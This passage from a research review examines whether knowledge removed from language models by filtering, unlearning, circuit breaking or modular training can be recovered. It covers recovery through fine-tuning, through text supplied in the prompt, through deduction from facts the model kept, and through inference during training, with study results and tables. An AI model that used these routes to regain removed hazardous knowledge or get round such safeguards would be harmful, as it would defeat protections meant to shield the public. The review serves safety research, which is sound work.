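The filters and subjects also differ. Most web pages mention medicine somewhere, so a document filter leaves many medical fragments in the training data, and a model trained on them has less to relearn. The specialised terms that O'Brien and colleagues filtered out are rare outside technical papers. Their baseline was also trained on about 27 times as much text as Glarou and Jaggi's largest one, and it takes longer to match a baseline with more knowledge.

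Even the size of each fine-tuning step affects the token count. Glarou and Jaggi used about 41,000 tokens per step, so their filtered model caught up in two or three steps. A single step in the Wikipedia experiment used 260,000 tokens of biology, more than Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models needed in total. Glarou and Jaggi also searched for the learning rate that reached the target fastest.

No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so nobody knows how much each contributes. The researchers measured different things, which is probably enough to rule out the most alarming interpretation, that a filtered model can recover a hazardous subject in three steps. Token counts are most useful for comparing safeguards within one experiment.

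### Does the fine-tuning needed rise or fall with size?

Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of pretraining, to catch up. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more, which they describe as contrary to the earlier finding. Much of the disagreement comes from the denominator used to measure fine-tuning.

Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more pretraining text, following a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computation. Their largest model had about 30 times as much as their smallest. If the fine-tuning text grew tenfold over the same range, its share of pretraining would fall by two thirds. Maiwald and colleagues pretrained every model on the same 315 billion tokens, so in their study the share rises whenever the number of fine-tuning tokens does.

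Glarou and Jaggi's larger suppressed models took more fine-tuning to restore, but less as a percentage of pretraining. From the smallest model to the largest, the fine-tuning needed rose about fivefold, from 0.39 to 2.09 million tokens. Pretraining grew faster, from about 2.3 to 21 billion tokens, so the percentage fell by about 40%, from about 0.017% to 0.010%.

An attacker pays for tokens and computation, so the absolute amounts matter more than their share of the developer's budget. With document filtering alone, Glarou and Jaggi's models needed slightly fewer tokens as they grew, from 0.13 million down to 0.10 million. The protein models needed more as they grew. Converted from computation to tokens, the amounts are roughly 0.3 to 0.4 billion at 150 million parameters, about one billion at 650 million, and 0.8 to 1.3 billion at three billion. The last two estimates overlap, so the number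 of tokens may have stopped rising. The cost in dollars kept rising, partly because each token takes about four times as much computation in the largest model as in the next largest.

Maiwald and colleagues had expected larger models to recover from fewer tokens. The larger models did improve faster per step, but filtering had also put them further behind, and in these experiments the larger gap outweighed the faster learning. Document-filtered medicine seems to be an exception, with the faster learning slightly outweighing the gap.

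Rathi and Radford warn that filtering may become more effective with model size only up to a point, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that slip through the filter. They call for experiments on models larger than seven billion parameters.

### When the filter misses something

How much medical text gets through a filter depends on how accurate its labels are. Rathi and Radford tested this by randomly flipping some of their classifier's labels, which left some medical tokens in the training data and removed some harmless ones. A small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective, but once there were many errors, more made little difference. Even their best classifier disagreed with the labels from Gemma's features 11% of the time, so the reported slowdowns already reflect some errors.

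One remedy for a poor classifier is to remove any text that looks even slightly medical. The classifier still removes a larger share of the medical text than of the harmless text, and a large enough model can learn the harmless subjects from what is left. Rathi and Radford found that this worked better as models grew, up to 521 million parameters, though it made the models somewhat worse at everything.

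Glarou and Jaggi made the same trade-off. The threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error would have left 15% of the medical documents in the training data, so they chose one that caught 99%, even though more than half of the documents it removed were not medical. For the suppression steps, they instead used only the documents that the classifier labeled medical with the highest confidence, 94% of which were medical. Putting a harmless document in the forget set does more damage than removing it from the training data, because it trains the model to suppress something it should know.

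Rathi and Radford also had the advantage of labelling their data with models far more capable than the ones they trained. A developer building the most capable model in the world has no stronger model to do the labelling.

### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, is a way to cope with missed labels. The developer lets the model learn from the unwanted text instead of filtering it out, but steers what it learns into a small set of reserved parameters and deletes them after training.

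Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version, selective gradient masking. They reserve a small part of every layer and treat each piece of training text according to its label:

| Label | Active parameters | Parameters that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted subject | All | Reserved ones only |
| Safe | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Uncertain | All | All |

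The rule for safe text trains the network to work without the reserved parameters, so deleting them does limited damage. Under the rule for uncertain text, unwanted text that the classifier missed can change the whole network. But most of that change occurs in the reserved parameters, because once they have specialised in a subject, they respond most strongly to any text about it, labelled or not. Shilov and colleagues confirmed part of this by measuring gradients, finding that unlabelled text on the unwanted subject changed the reserved parameters much more than other text did.

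The researchers measured how much unwanted knowledge leaks outside the reserved parameters in models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was unlabeled. After the researchers deleted the reserved parameters, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on just 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabeled amount. With data filtering, all 144 million tokens would have had their full effect. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. This is encouraging, but these models are tiny, and Spanish is probably easier to separate from English than hazardous biology is from ordinary biology.

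In the Wikipedia experiment, the missed labels came from the classifier's own errors. The model trained with selective masking needed 92 million tokens to relearn biology, the same as the model trained with the broad filter, but it had kept more knowledge of chemistry and medicine. It needed 5% to 6% more computation than an ordinary model to reach the same general ability.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to several subjects at once. They add a small module for each subject to every layer, and a developer can switch the modules on or off separately. From a single training run, a company could give virologists a version with the virology module and everyone else a version without it. Filtering would require training a separate model for each version. Before releasing the weights openly, the developer would have to delete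 the modules.

They tested this in models of 800 million parameters with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. They measured removal by the fraction of its training that the baseline needed to reach the same loss as the model being tested, so 1 means that nothing is missing and lower values mean more successful removal. When every document had a correct label, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering. When half the documents had no label, the value for the removed subjects was 0.85 with filtering and 0.60 with modules. A value of 0.60 corresponds to a less than twofold slowdown, far below Rathi and Radford's 7,000-fold slowdown. The four subjects made up only 1% of the training text, so the baseline had probably learned little about them that it couldn't also have learned from general text.

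Roland and colleagues also trained models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters with complete labels. In the larger models, modules and filtering both removed more knowledge of the unwanted subjects, and fine-tuning restored less of it. But the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same half a million tokens, a much smaller share of a large model's training than of a small one's. They expect much more text to restore some of the knowledge, even in filtered models. Glarou and Jaggi's largest suppressed model would also have fallen short of the baseline after half a million tokens, but it caught up after about two million.

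## Can a model use removed knowledge when someone supplies it?

Models can usually use removed knowledge when someone supplies it in the prompt. This requires only the right text, so users of closed models can do it too. When researchers gave filtered models a passage containing the answer to a question on hazardous biology, the models did almost as well as the unfiltered baseline. Circuit breaking largely prevented this. Some unlearning methods also stop a model from using supplied text, though many developers would consider that a fault.

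### The ununlearning argument

Shumailov and colleagues call the problem "ununlearning". They define it as using in-context learning to give a model knowledge that its developer removed or that it never had. Let $M$ be the original model, $\hat{M}$ the model after removal, and $x$ a question that depends on the removed knowledge. Ununlearning has succeeded if

$$\hat{M}(\text{supplied text} + x) \approx M(x),$$

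which means that the altered model answers about as well with the text as the original did without it.

Developers remove knowledge for safety to limit what a model can do, but what it can do depends on all the information it has when it answers, including the prompt and any documents it can retrieve. Unlearning and data filtering affect only the weights, so even a model that never saw the material in training can still read it in a prompt or a retrieved document.

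How much text a user has to supply depends on what knowledge the model retained. Shumailov and colleagues imagine a developer who removes every use of the word "bomb" from the training data. The model would lose the word's meaning but retain its knowledge of chemistry, so the user would only have to supply a definition. Most developers would remove more. The filters in *Deep Ignorance*, for example, removed whole documents, which a definition could not replace. The more a developer removes, the more the user has to supply, until the model contributes little beyond its ability to read and reason.

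The argument also assumes that the model reasons well enough to combine the new text with the knowledge it kept. Shumailov and colleagues concede that models can't solve every task from a description alone, so the argument is weaker for small models and should get stronger as models improve. The argument further assumes that nothing in the model interferes with reading the text.

They conclude that developers also need content filtering, which screens prompts and answers rather than training data. They expect this screening to be imperfect, because the same question can be harmless in one context and harmful in another. Even a refusal can help a malicious user by revealing which procedure is worth pursuing. They would like a way to limit a model's reasoning about a subject whatever the prompt contains. Circuit breaking comes close to this in principle, and *Deep Ignorance* tested how well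 it works.

### The open-book test

O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions about the abstracts of 1,000 papers from WMDP's biology forget set. Each question was supposed to have a single correct answer that experts would know without the abstract, and to be hard for non-experts without the abstract but trivial with it. The researchers tested each model twice, once with only the questions (closed book) and once with the relevant abstract in the prompt (open book).

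In the study's closed-book test, the filtered models scored close to chance. In the open-book test they did much better, scoring just below the unfiltered baseline. The study plots these scores but doesn't print their values. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model does best when it can combine the passage with relevant knowledge in its weights, and the filtered models lacked that knowledge.

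Filtered models did much worse in the open-book test if they had also been trained with circuit breaking, even though the text they were given contained the answer. Some of these models also had latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations to provoke the unwanted behaviour and then trains the model against it.

The difference arises because a filtered model processes the abstract like any other text, while circuit breaking responds to harmful material wherever it appears. An abstract in the prompt can therefore trigger circuit breaking as easily as a question can.

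Some versions of circuit breaking weaken a model's general abilities more than others. EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the page that accompanies the baseline model, gives results for ordinary tests without a supplied passage. Circuit breaking lowered the strongly filtered model's score on the robust WMDP set to 25.0%, the score expected from guessing. But it also lowered the model's MMLU score from 43.2% to 39.5% and its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 55.9% to 48.0%. With latent adversarial training added, the WMDP score was 27.8%, MMLU fell only to 42.1%, and HellaSwag did not fall.

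None of the safeguards withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. Circuit breaking is therefore mainly useful to a company that keeps its weights private.

The test was easier for the filtered models than a real search would be, because every passage was relevant and contained the answer. A real search also returns misleading and contradictory documents. But the test probably understates the problem for leading models, which can get much more out of a document than these small models can.

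### Supplying facts and supplying examples

A prompt can also help a model without containing the missing fact. In a separate test, O'Brien and colleagues put 16 other questions and their answers in the prompt before asking a WMDP question. This resembles the split-facts test, except that the examples are in the prompt and the weights don't change. If the score rises, the examples may have helped the model recall something it already knew, or they may have taught it what the right options in such a test tend to look like.

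The filtered models scored lower than the baseline in this test but higher than the circuit-broken ones. The examples helped them less when the answer options were hidden, which suggests that part of the gain came from exploiting the multiple-choice format. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them resistant to the examples.

Examples can bring out only knowledge the weights still contain, so they should fail if removal was thorough. But a model can use a fact it is given even if removal was perfect. A test with examples can therefore help a developer check whether unlearning removed a fact, while a good score on an open-book test, where the fact is supplied, isn't evidence that the weights still store it.

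### Does the model add anything to the passage?

O'Brien and colleagues raise an objection to their own result. A user who can find hazardous information through a model's search tool could also search for it directly, so the model probably offers little extra help. Their test design supports this objection, because they asked for questions that a non-expert with the abstract would find trivial, and someone with the abstract would hardly need a model to answer those.

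But finding a passage is often only the first step of a task. Suppose an amateur wants to restore an old pipe organ and has the builder's notebooks, which are in German and partly contradict each other. The notebooks contain every fact the job requires, but the amateur still can't do it. A model trained without any text about organs could still use its general knowledge of German, woodworking and acoustics to translate the notebooks, explain the terms, work out which measurements to trust and adapt the plan to the amateur's tools.

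The open-book test measured whether a model could find an answer in one short text, and it had no human participants, so it can't show how much of this help a filtered model would give with hazardous biology. A better experiment would give novices the same documents and compare those working alone, those assisted by a filtered model, and those assisted by an unfiltered one.

The objection is strongest when a person lacks only one plainly stated fact, and much weaker when they have the documents but can't understand or apply them. The second case matters more as models get better at technical work. O'Brien and colleagues don't treat their objection as decisive either. In their post about the study, they call for tamper-resistant methods that also "prevent models from reasoning about undesirable knowledge".

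Filtering may still hinder someone who relies on the model to search for information. A model that lacks a subject's vocabulary may be unable to identify what to search for, and the test didn't cover this step because it supplied the right abstract.

### Why some developers want to keep this ability

For other kinds of removed knowledge, a model that can't use supplied text is broken. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (Peng, Afshar and colleagues, 2026) covers copyrighted books and personal records. A company may have to erase a customer's income from a model's weights, but the customer may later paste it into a prompt and ask for help with a tax return.

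One study tested six unlearning methods on two open-weight models, Gemma-2B-IT and Qwen3-8B, using the invented authors in the TOFU benchmark. After unlearning 5% of the authors, the models answered questions about them with and without the answer in the prompt. On Gemma, RMU, gradient ascent and gradient difference reduced the scores almost to zero even when the prompt included the answer. Given a passage about one author's writing on his native Kuwait, the model treated with RMU just repeated the syllable "den". NPO and UnDIAL did less damage but still lowered the scores by at least 15.5%.

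To prevent this, Peng and colleagues add a third term to the usual forget and retain losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{context}}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{context}} = \mathbb{E}_{(q,c)}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid q, c)\,\big\|\,p_{\text{original}}(\cdot \mid q, c)\big)$$

Here $q$ is a question about forgotten material, $c$ is a text containing the answer, and $\beta$ is the weight of the new term. The KL divergence measures how far the model's response to the question and text together is from the original model's response. Training therefore pushes the model to fail when given the question alone and to respond as the original model did when the text is included.

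Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 1:

| Model | Method | Answer supplied: usual method | Answer supplied: with context term | No text: usual method | No text: with context term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | RMU | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Gemma-2B-IT | NPO | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2B-IT | UnDIAL | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-8B | RMU | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
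| Qwen3-8B | NPO | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | UnDIAL | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

The context term almost completely restored the models' ability to use supplied text. With RMU and UnDIAL, the models forgot roughly as much as they did without it, while with NPO they forgot slightly less. In a check on a single question, RMU with the context term gave the right answer even when the passage was reworded or required a simple inference. Scores fell when the answer was buried in a longer text or mixed with contradictory statements, but stayed well above those of the usual methods.

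A developer worried about weapons would prefer the table's result for ordinary RMU, which prevented the model from using the supplied facts. Adding the context term removed that protection. These results also complicate the ununlearning argument of Shumailov and colleagues, who reasoned that if supplied text defeats even perfect removal, imperfect unlearning must do worse. RMU is a crude method, but it blocked supplied text here because it damaged the model's processing of the whole subject, which perfect removal would not do. However, Peng and colleagues did not test hazardous knowledge, and fine-tuning easily reverses RMU in other experiments, so this is weak support for using RMU as a barrier.

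Some researchers want models to depend on supplied text for nearly all their facts. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on anonymised text so that they would memorise very little. Without supporting text, a three-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way scored 3.8% on LAMA and 1.9% on SQuAD, two tests of factual knowledge. The same model trained on ordinary text scored 40.3% and 39.7%. When models of this kind answered from supplied text, the average gap between their confidence and accuracy was 0.091, compared with 0.128 for ordinary models. Storing facts and using supplied ones therefore seem to be largely separate abilities, as the ununlearning argument requires.

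O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this separation could also be useful for hazardous subjects. Biology that could help an attacker also has legitimate uses, so a company could offer everyone a filtered model and connect it to a restricted database only for trusted users. The company would need only one set of weights, and could correct the database or withdraw someone's access without retraining the model.

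They have not built such a system. It would work only for closed models and would protect only information that untrusted users can't get elsewhere. Anyone can paste a published paper into a prompt, so the company would still have to screen what users supply.

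## Can a model deduce a removed fact from facts it kept?

When a developer uses unlearning to remove a single fact from a model, the model usually keeps other facts that imply it. The model also often keeps answering questions whose answers depend on the removed fact. The developer can remove the supporting facts too, but then the model loses useful knowledge. Nearly all the evidence concerns people, places and fictional characters. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a model can deduce hazardous technical facts it has lost.

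### Deductive closure

If unlearning removes the fact that Anna is Clara's parent but the model still knows that Clara is Anna's child, the removed fact follows from one it kept. The deductive closure of a set of facts consists of those facts and everything that follows from them. To prevent a fact from being deduced, a developer has to remove enough other facts that it is no longer in the deductive closure of those that remain.

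Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, call this deep unlearning. Let $K$ be the facts the model knew, $U$ the facts that unlearning removed, $R$ a set of rules for drawing conclusions, and $\Omega$ the deductive closure. Unlearning of a target fact $k$ is deep if

$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U,\; R),$$

where $K \setminus U$ stands for the facts that are left.

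A slightly larger family shows how quickly the number of facts grows. Anna and Boris are married and have two children, Clara and David. The model knows seven facts, and the developer wants to remove the first:

1. Anna's child is Clara.
2. Clara's mother is Anna.
3. Anna's husband is Boris.
4. Clara's father is Boris.
5. Anna's child is David.
6. Clara's brother is David.
7. David's mother is Anna.

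This example uses three rules of the kind Wu and colleagues use: a woman's children are the people whose mother she is, a husband's children are also his wife's, and siblings have the same mother. (The rules ignore stepfamilies.) The target then follows from fact 2 alone, from facts 3 and 4 together, and from facts 5 and 6 together. The developer has to remove facts 1 and 2, either fact 3 or fact 4, and either fact 6 or both facts 5 and 7. Removing fact 5 without fact 7 doesn't help, because fact 7 implies fact 5.

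The solution that removes the fewest facts still removes four of the seven to hide one. The model can no longer identify Clara's mother or brother, and it has also lost either her father's identity or the fact that her parents are married. A user might need any of these facts for a harmless question.

### Which supporting facts survive?

Wu and colleagues tested this on an invented network of 100 people with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules. They taught the facts to four models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters by fine-tuning, then tried to unlearn 55 family relationships, one at a time. Hiding a single relationship could require removing more than 10 facts.

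They scored the results on recall and accuracy. Recall is the share of the facts needing removal that unlearning did remove. If more than one set of removals would be sufficient, recall is calculated with the set that gives the highest score. Accuracy is the share of all other facts that the model still answers correctly. In the family above, a method that removed only facts 1 and 2 would have a recall of 50% and an accuracy of 100%.

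None of the four unlearning methods reached 80% on both recall and accuracy with any model. Gradient ascent did best overall. With accuracy held at 80% or more, its recall was 75% on Llama 2 7B and 73% on Llama 3 8B. Pushing recall to at least 80% lowered accuracy to 77% and 72%, respectively. Most of the damage was to facts close to the target. The Llama models kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships. Gradient ascent could remove the target fact alone with little loss.

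A recall of 80% is also a lenient standard, because a model can deduce the target if even one route to it remains. In Anna's family, removing three of the four facts that must be removed would give a recall of 75%, but the model could still deduce the target.

Real knowledge rarely comes with exact rules, so *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to judge what could be inferred. The study unlearned 200 encyclopedia facts from each of two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and collected the related facts that each model retained. OpenAI's o4-mini then rated, from 0 to 5, how strongly those related facts alone supported the removed fact. In most settings, the score for unlearning effectiveness, where 1 means complete success, fell by at least 20% once related facts counted. Some of these percentages are large only because the original score was tiny (a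 fall from 0.027 to 0.007 counts as 74%). Stronger evidence comes from a method that kept 85% of Qwen's answers about neighbouring facts unchanged, where the score fell from 0.70 to 0.53.

In one example, a model had become uncertain about who designed Brookfield Place, a building in Toronto, but it retained two related facts: the architecture firm was known for its work with a certain property company, and that company owned the building. These facts don't prove that the firm designed the building, but they make it a good guess. That guess is still useful to someone looking for the answer, so a strict deductive closure understates what the surviving facts reveal.

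### Do models answer indirect questions?

The surviving facts in these two studies would let a capable reasoner recover the target. Neither study asked the unlearned model to do the reasoning itself. Choi, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Chains*, asked models multi-hop questions, which combine two or more facts. They might unlearn the fact that Elon Musk is the CEO of Tesla, then ask for the birthplace of Tesla's CEO. They removed 523 single facts and measured how often the right answer was the model's top prediction. Each method included training on a retain set:

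| Model | Method | Direct questions | Multi-hop questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Before unlearning | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gradient ascent | 66.8% | 88.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | "I don't know" training | 65.4% | 90.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | NPO | 66.8% | 90.0% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | Before unlearning | 89.1% | 81.4% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | Gradient ascent | 34.9% | 80.9% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | "I don't know" training | 38.8% | 91.1% |
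| Phi-3.5 Mini | NPO | 36.6% | 88.5% |

Unlearning barely affected the multi-hop questions. Without the retain set, both kinds of score collapsed, but so did the scores on everything else.

The gap does not prove that the models deduced the missing fact. A single training article may have stated where Tesla's CEO was born, in which case a model could answer without the intermediate name. Llama also still answered two thirds of the direct questions, so it had kept many of the facts. But those surviving answers can't easily explain a multi-hop score of 90%.

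Choi and colleagues' remedy breaks each question into smaller ones and refuses to answer if the unlearned model is very uncertain about any of them. The original model drafts the intermediate answers, so the method can protect only a model that stays on the developer's servers.

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tried six forms of indirect question on three models, using Wikidata facts and the Harry Potter books. For example, if the removed fact is that a man was a French citizen, a chain question asks on which continent he held citizenship, without mentioning France. They measured forget quality, the percentage by which unlearning reduced the model's accuracy:

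$$\text{forget quality} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{accuracy before unlearning}}$$

These are the results for three of the six methods on the smallest and largest models:

| Question | Llama 3.1 8B: gradient ascent | Llama: NPO | Llama: RMU | Qwen3-32B: gradient ascent | Qwen: NPO | Qwen: RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 72.0 | 71.9 | 22.0 | 17.6 | 58.9 | 50.7 |
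| Chain of linked facts | 82.8 | 60.6 | 33.0 | 34.1 | 65.9 | 49.4 |
| General rule applied to a case | 76.7 | 63.0 | 6.8 | 20.0 | 55.0 | 45.6 |
| Same thing under another name | 69.1 | 59.9 | 81.6 | 18.0 | 50.0 | 41.8 |
| Property that several things share | 74.7 | 44.3 | 87.9 | 25.4 | 66.1 | 35.4 |
| Elimination of other candidates | 33.3 | 31.4 | 81.3 | 17.6 | 15.9 | 29.5 |
| False consequence, so false premise | 88.6 | 26.8 | 10.6 | 55.5 | 41.8 | 33.6 |

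Unlearning sometimes worked on indirect questions too. Gradient ascent suppressed chain questions more than direct ones on both models in the table. But every method worked poorly on some type of question, and a developer who tested only direct and chain questions would often miss it. For instance, NPO cut Qwen's accuracy by 66% on chain questions but by only 16% on elimination questions.

Some of these differences may come from guessing, since there are far fewer continents than countries and an elimination question narrows the choice further. Forget quality doesn't correct for this. A method that shifts the model's attention away from key words had a forget quality of −54.8 on Llama's rule questions, meaning that accuracy rose after unlearning, which is hard to explain by leftover knowledge alone.

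Whether a model can combine facts also depends on whether it can write out its reasoning. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) tested four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, after fine-tuning them on separate invented facts. The models recalled each fact perfectly. They combined the facts well when they wrote out their reasoning, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. A test that allows no written reasoning may therefore miss deductions that the same model could make with it.

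### Cutting the supporting facts

If a model can deduce a removed fact from facts it kept, a developer can look for those facts and unlearn them too. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) automated this process in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*. In one of their examples, the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings follows from both being children of Arthur and Molly.

The method starts from Ron and asks the model for related people and facts, step by step, until it finds routes to Ginny. It also reads the model's internal activations to find names that never appear in its answers. A second language model discards routes that don't support the target fact. The remaining routes form a network in which people are points and facts are the lines between them. Ron connects to Ginny through Arthur and also through Molly, so the developer has to cut one line on each route.

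When routes share lines, a good choice of cuts can break many routes at once. Wang and colleagues use a standard calculation, the minimum cut, to find the cheapest set of lines $C$ that breaks every route:

$$C^* = \arg\min_{C} \sum_{t \in C} c(t)$$

The penalty $c(t)$ for removing fact $t$ is the model's confidence in it, so the calculation tends to remove low-confidence facts. Confidence is a rough proxy for usefulness, since a model can have high confidence in a trivial fact.

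The experiment was run on Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, using the 100 Harry Potter facts with the most supporting routes. The table shows the results for NPO with a retain set. A score of 1 for broken routes means the model lost at least one fact on every route.

| Model | Facts unlearned | Broken routes | Nearby facts unchanged | Reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Target only | 0.555 | 94.8% | 88.0% |
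| Qwen3.5-27B | Target and all supporting facts | 0.947 | 61.3% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Target and minimum cut | 0.883 | 89.1% | 88.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Target only | 0.387 | 92.6% | 77.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Target and all supporting facts | 0.999 | 19.6% | 66.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Target and minimum cut | 0.583 | 84.4% | 74.4% |

On Qwen, the cut achieved most of the forgetting with little damage. On Gemma, it left open many routes for deducing the removed fact. Removing all the supporting facts was worse, because it erased most of what Gemma knew about the surrounding characters. When done with plain gradient ascent, it destroyed the model, which scored a perfect 1 for broken routes but 0 on the reasoning test.

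The method can cut only the routes it finds. On Gemma, the search found 1,376 valid routes, while a reference network built from the books contained 2,794. The score, which measures broken routes, also fell as the list of targets grew. Across five unlearning methods on Qwen, it averaged 0.99 for 50 targets, 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. A hazardous subject would involve thousands of targets, and there would be no book to build a reference network from. The experiment did not test whether the models could still work out that Ron and Ginny are siblings.

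### Inference during training

A model can also draw conclusions while it trains. A filter might remove every statement of a fact but leave hints scattered across thousands of harmless documents. Out-of-context reasoning means inferring something from such hints in the training data when none of them are in the prompt.

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested for it with this problem in mind. In their best-known task, they gave five cities code names such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements for each. Every statement gave a distance or direction to a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away, with some noise added. No single statement identified the city. They then asked the model what City 50337 was, without letting it reason in writing, and it could answer that it was Paris. They built four other tasks on the same principle:

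| Task | Training data | Hidden information | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances and directions to known cities | Which city it is | Named the right city 56% of the time |
| Coins | Single coin flips | How biased the coin is | Low accuracy, but its probabilities told a 70% coin from an 80% coin in 22 of 24 models |
| Functions | Single inputs and outputs of 19 arithmetic functions | What each function does | Defined most of the simple ones |
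| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs from two functions with no names | Which two functions they are | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden zeros and ones are odd or even | Each hidden value | Gave the right values an average probability of 80% |

The models could use what they had inferred. When asked for a typical food of the unnamed city, with foods from neighbouring countries as the wrong options, they gave the correct answer an average probability of 57%. They could also work out a function's input from its output.

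The models did worse when the hidden structure was more complicated. They struggled with functions that both multiply and add, and were only slightly better than the baseline at chaining two functions together. Results varied a lot between training runs and with the wording of the question. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to deduce dangerous knowledge this way, because it would take much more complex reasoning. That judgement is now two years old and concerned much weaker models than today's.

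Later work suggests that the Paris result involves less deduction than it seems to. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the locations and functions tasks with Gemma 3 12B. They fine-tuned a single layer and found that it learned to add nearly the same vector to the model's activations every time. Training just one such vector and adding it wherever the code name appeared worked about as well. They hypothesize that the model already represents Tokyo, for example, along with everything it knows about the city, and that fine-tuning finds a vector that makes the model treat the code name like the real one.

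The explanation is incomplete. The trained vectors had little in common with the difference between the model's activations for the code name and the real name, and repeated training runs produced quite different vectors. When the researchers fine-tuned all the layers instead, the model showed almost no out-of-context reasoning on these two tasks, so the effect also depends on the training method.

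If the hypothesis is right, deducing a removed fact should be harder for a model trained on filtered data than for an unlearned model. A model can attach a new label to Paris because it learned about Paris in pretraining. A model that never learned a hazardous concept would have to build it from the hints. An unlearned model often still has the concept in its weights, so it may only need to attach the label.

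### From family trees to hazardous biology

Family relationships follow exact rules, and a few short facts are enough to answer each question. Much technical knowledge consists of separate experimental findings that can't be derived this way. In this respect, tests on family relationships overstate how much technical knowledge a model could deduce.

In other respects they understate it. A short list of good candidates may be enough for an attacker. Technical subjects also have general principles that support many specific conclusions, and developers want to keep those principles. The principles may also be harder to remove. *GONE* (2026) found that commonsense relations were much harder to unlearn from Llama 3 8B than specific facts from Wikidata.

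*RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) tested versions of Llama 3 8B that had undergone WMDP biology unlearning with eight methods. It used almost 353,000 questions drawn from Wikipedia articles at increasing distances from the removed topics. Accuracy fell most on questions close to those topics and recovered further away. But even on the closest topics, it fell much less than on the WMDP questions themselves. Much of the knowledge related to the removed facts therefore survives, though the study did not test whether a model could use it to deduce them.

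In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan wrote two sets of questions about the same claims from research papers, made models unlearn one set, and tested them on both. With medical claims and gradient difference, OLMo 3 7B's accuracy fell from 79% to 36% on the unlearned questions but only from 66% to 61% on the others. NPO with a retain set lowered both scores sharply on Llama 3 8B, but it also cut the model's MMLU score from 65% to 47%. The claims are technical knowledge, but the experiment tests whether models can still answer rephrased questions about them, not whether models can deduce them from other facts.

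*Deep Ignorance* provides the best indirect evidence. Its filtered models kept plenty of general biology but still scored close to chance on WMDP when the answer options were not shown. If the answers had followed easily from what the models still knew, the models should have scored higher. However, the models were small, and the test did not let them write out their reasoning. A direct test would give a much stronger filtered model time to reason. It would also separate the questions into those whose answers follow from permitted knowledge and those whose answers depend on an isolated finding.

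## Can a model reinvent removed knowledge by reasoning or experiment?

Models can reinvent some removed knowledge. After researchers made small models unlearn 20 classic algorithms, the models worked out some of the simpler ones again, but they never found nine of the 20 without hints. Much stronger models have proved theorems that nobody had proved before, so those failures are weak evidence of what a leading model could work out. But even the strongest model can't settle a question by reasoning alone when several answers fit everything it knows, and in those cases someone has to run an experiment.

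### Unlearning as a test of discovery

The deductions in the previous section combined a few short facts. Reinventing a whole method takes many more steps, and Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposed using unlearning to test whether models can do it. Yang wanted to know if models can produce new knowledge or only recombine what they have read. Ordinary tests can't distinguish the two, because the training data may contain the answers. Yang would make the model unlearn a known result, such as a theorem, along with its "forget-closure", meaning every paraphrase, proof and intermediate result that leads to it. The model would then get some axioms and tools and try to derive the result again, and a proof checker or a set of hidden tests would judge the attempt.

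Yang ran no experiments. A model that passed this test would have recovered the removed knowledge, which a developer who wanted it gone would count as a failure. The test would be harder than recovering knowledge from a real unlearned model, because developers can't remove every supporting fact without losing too much else.

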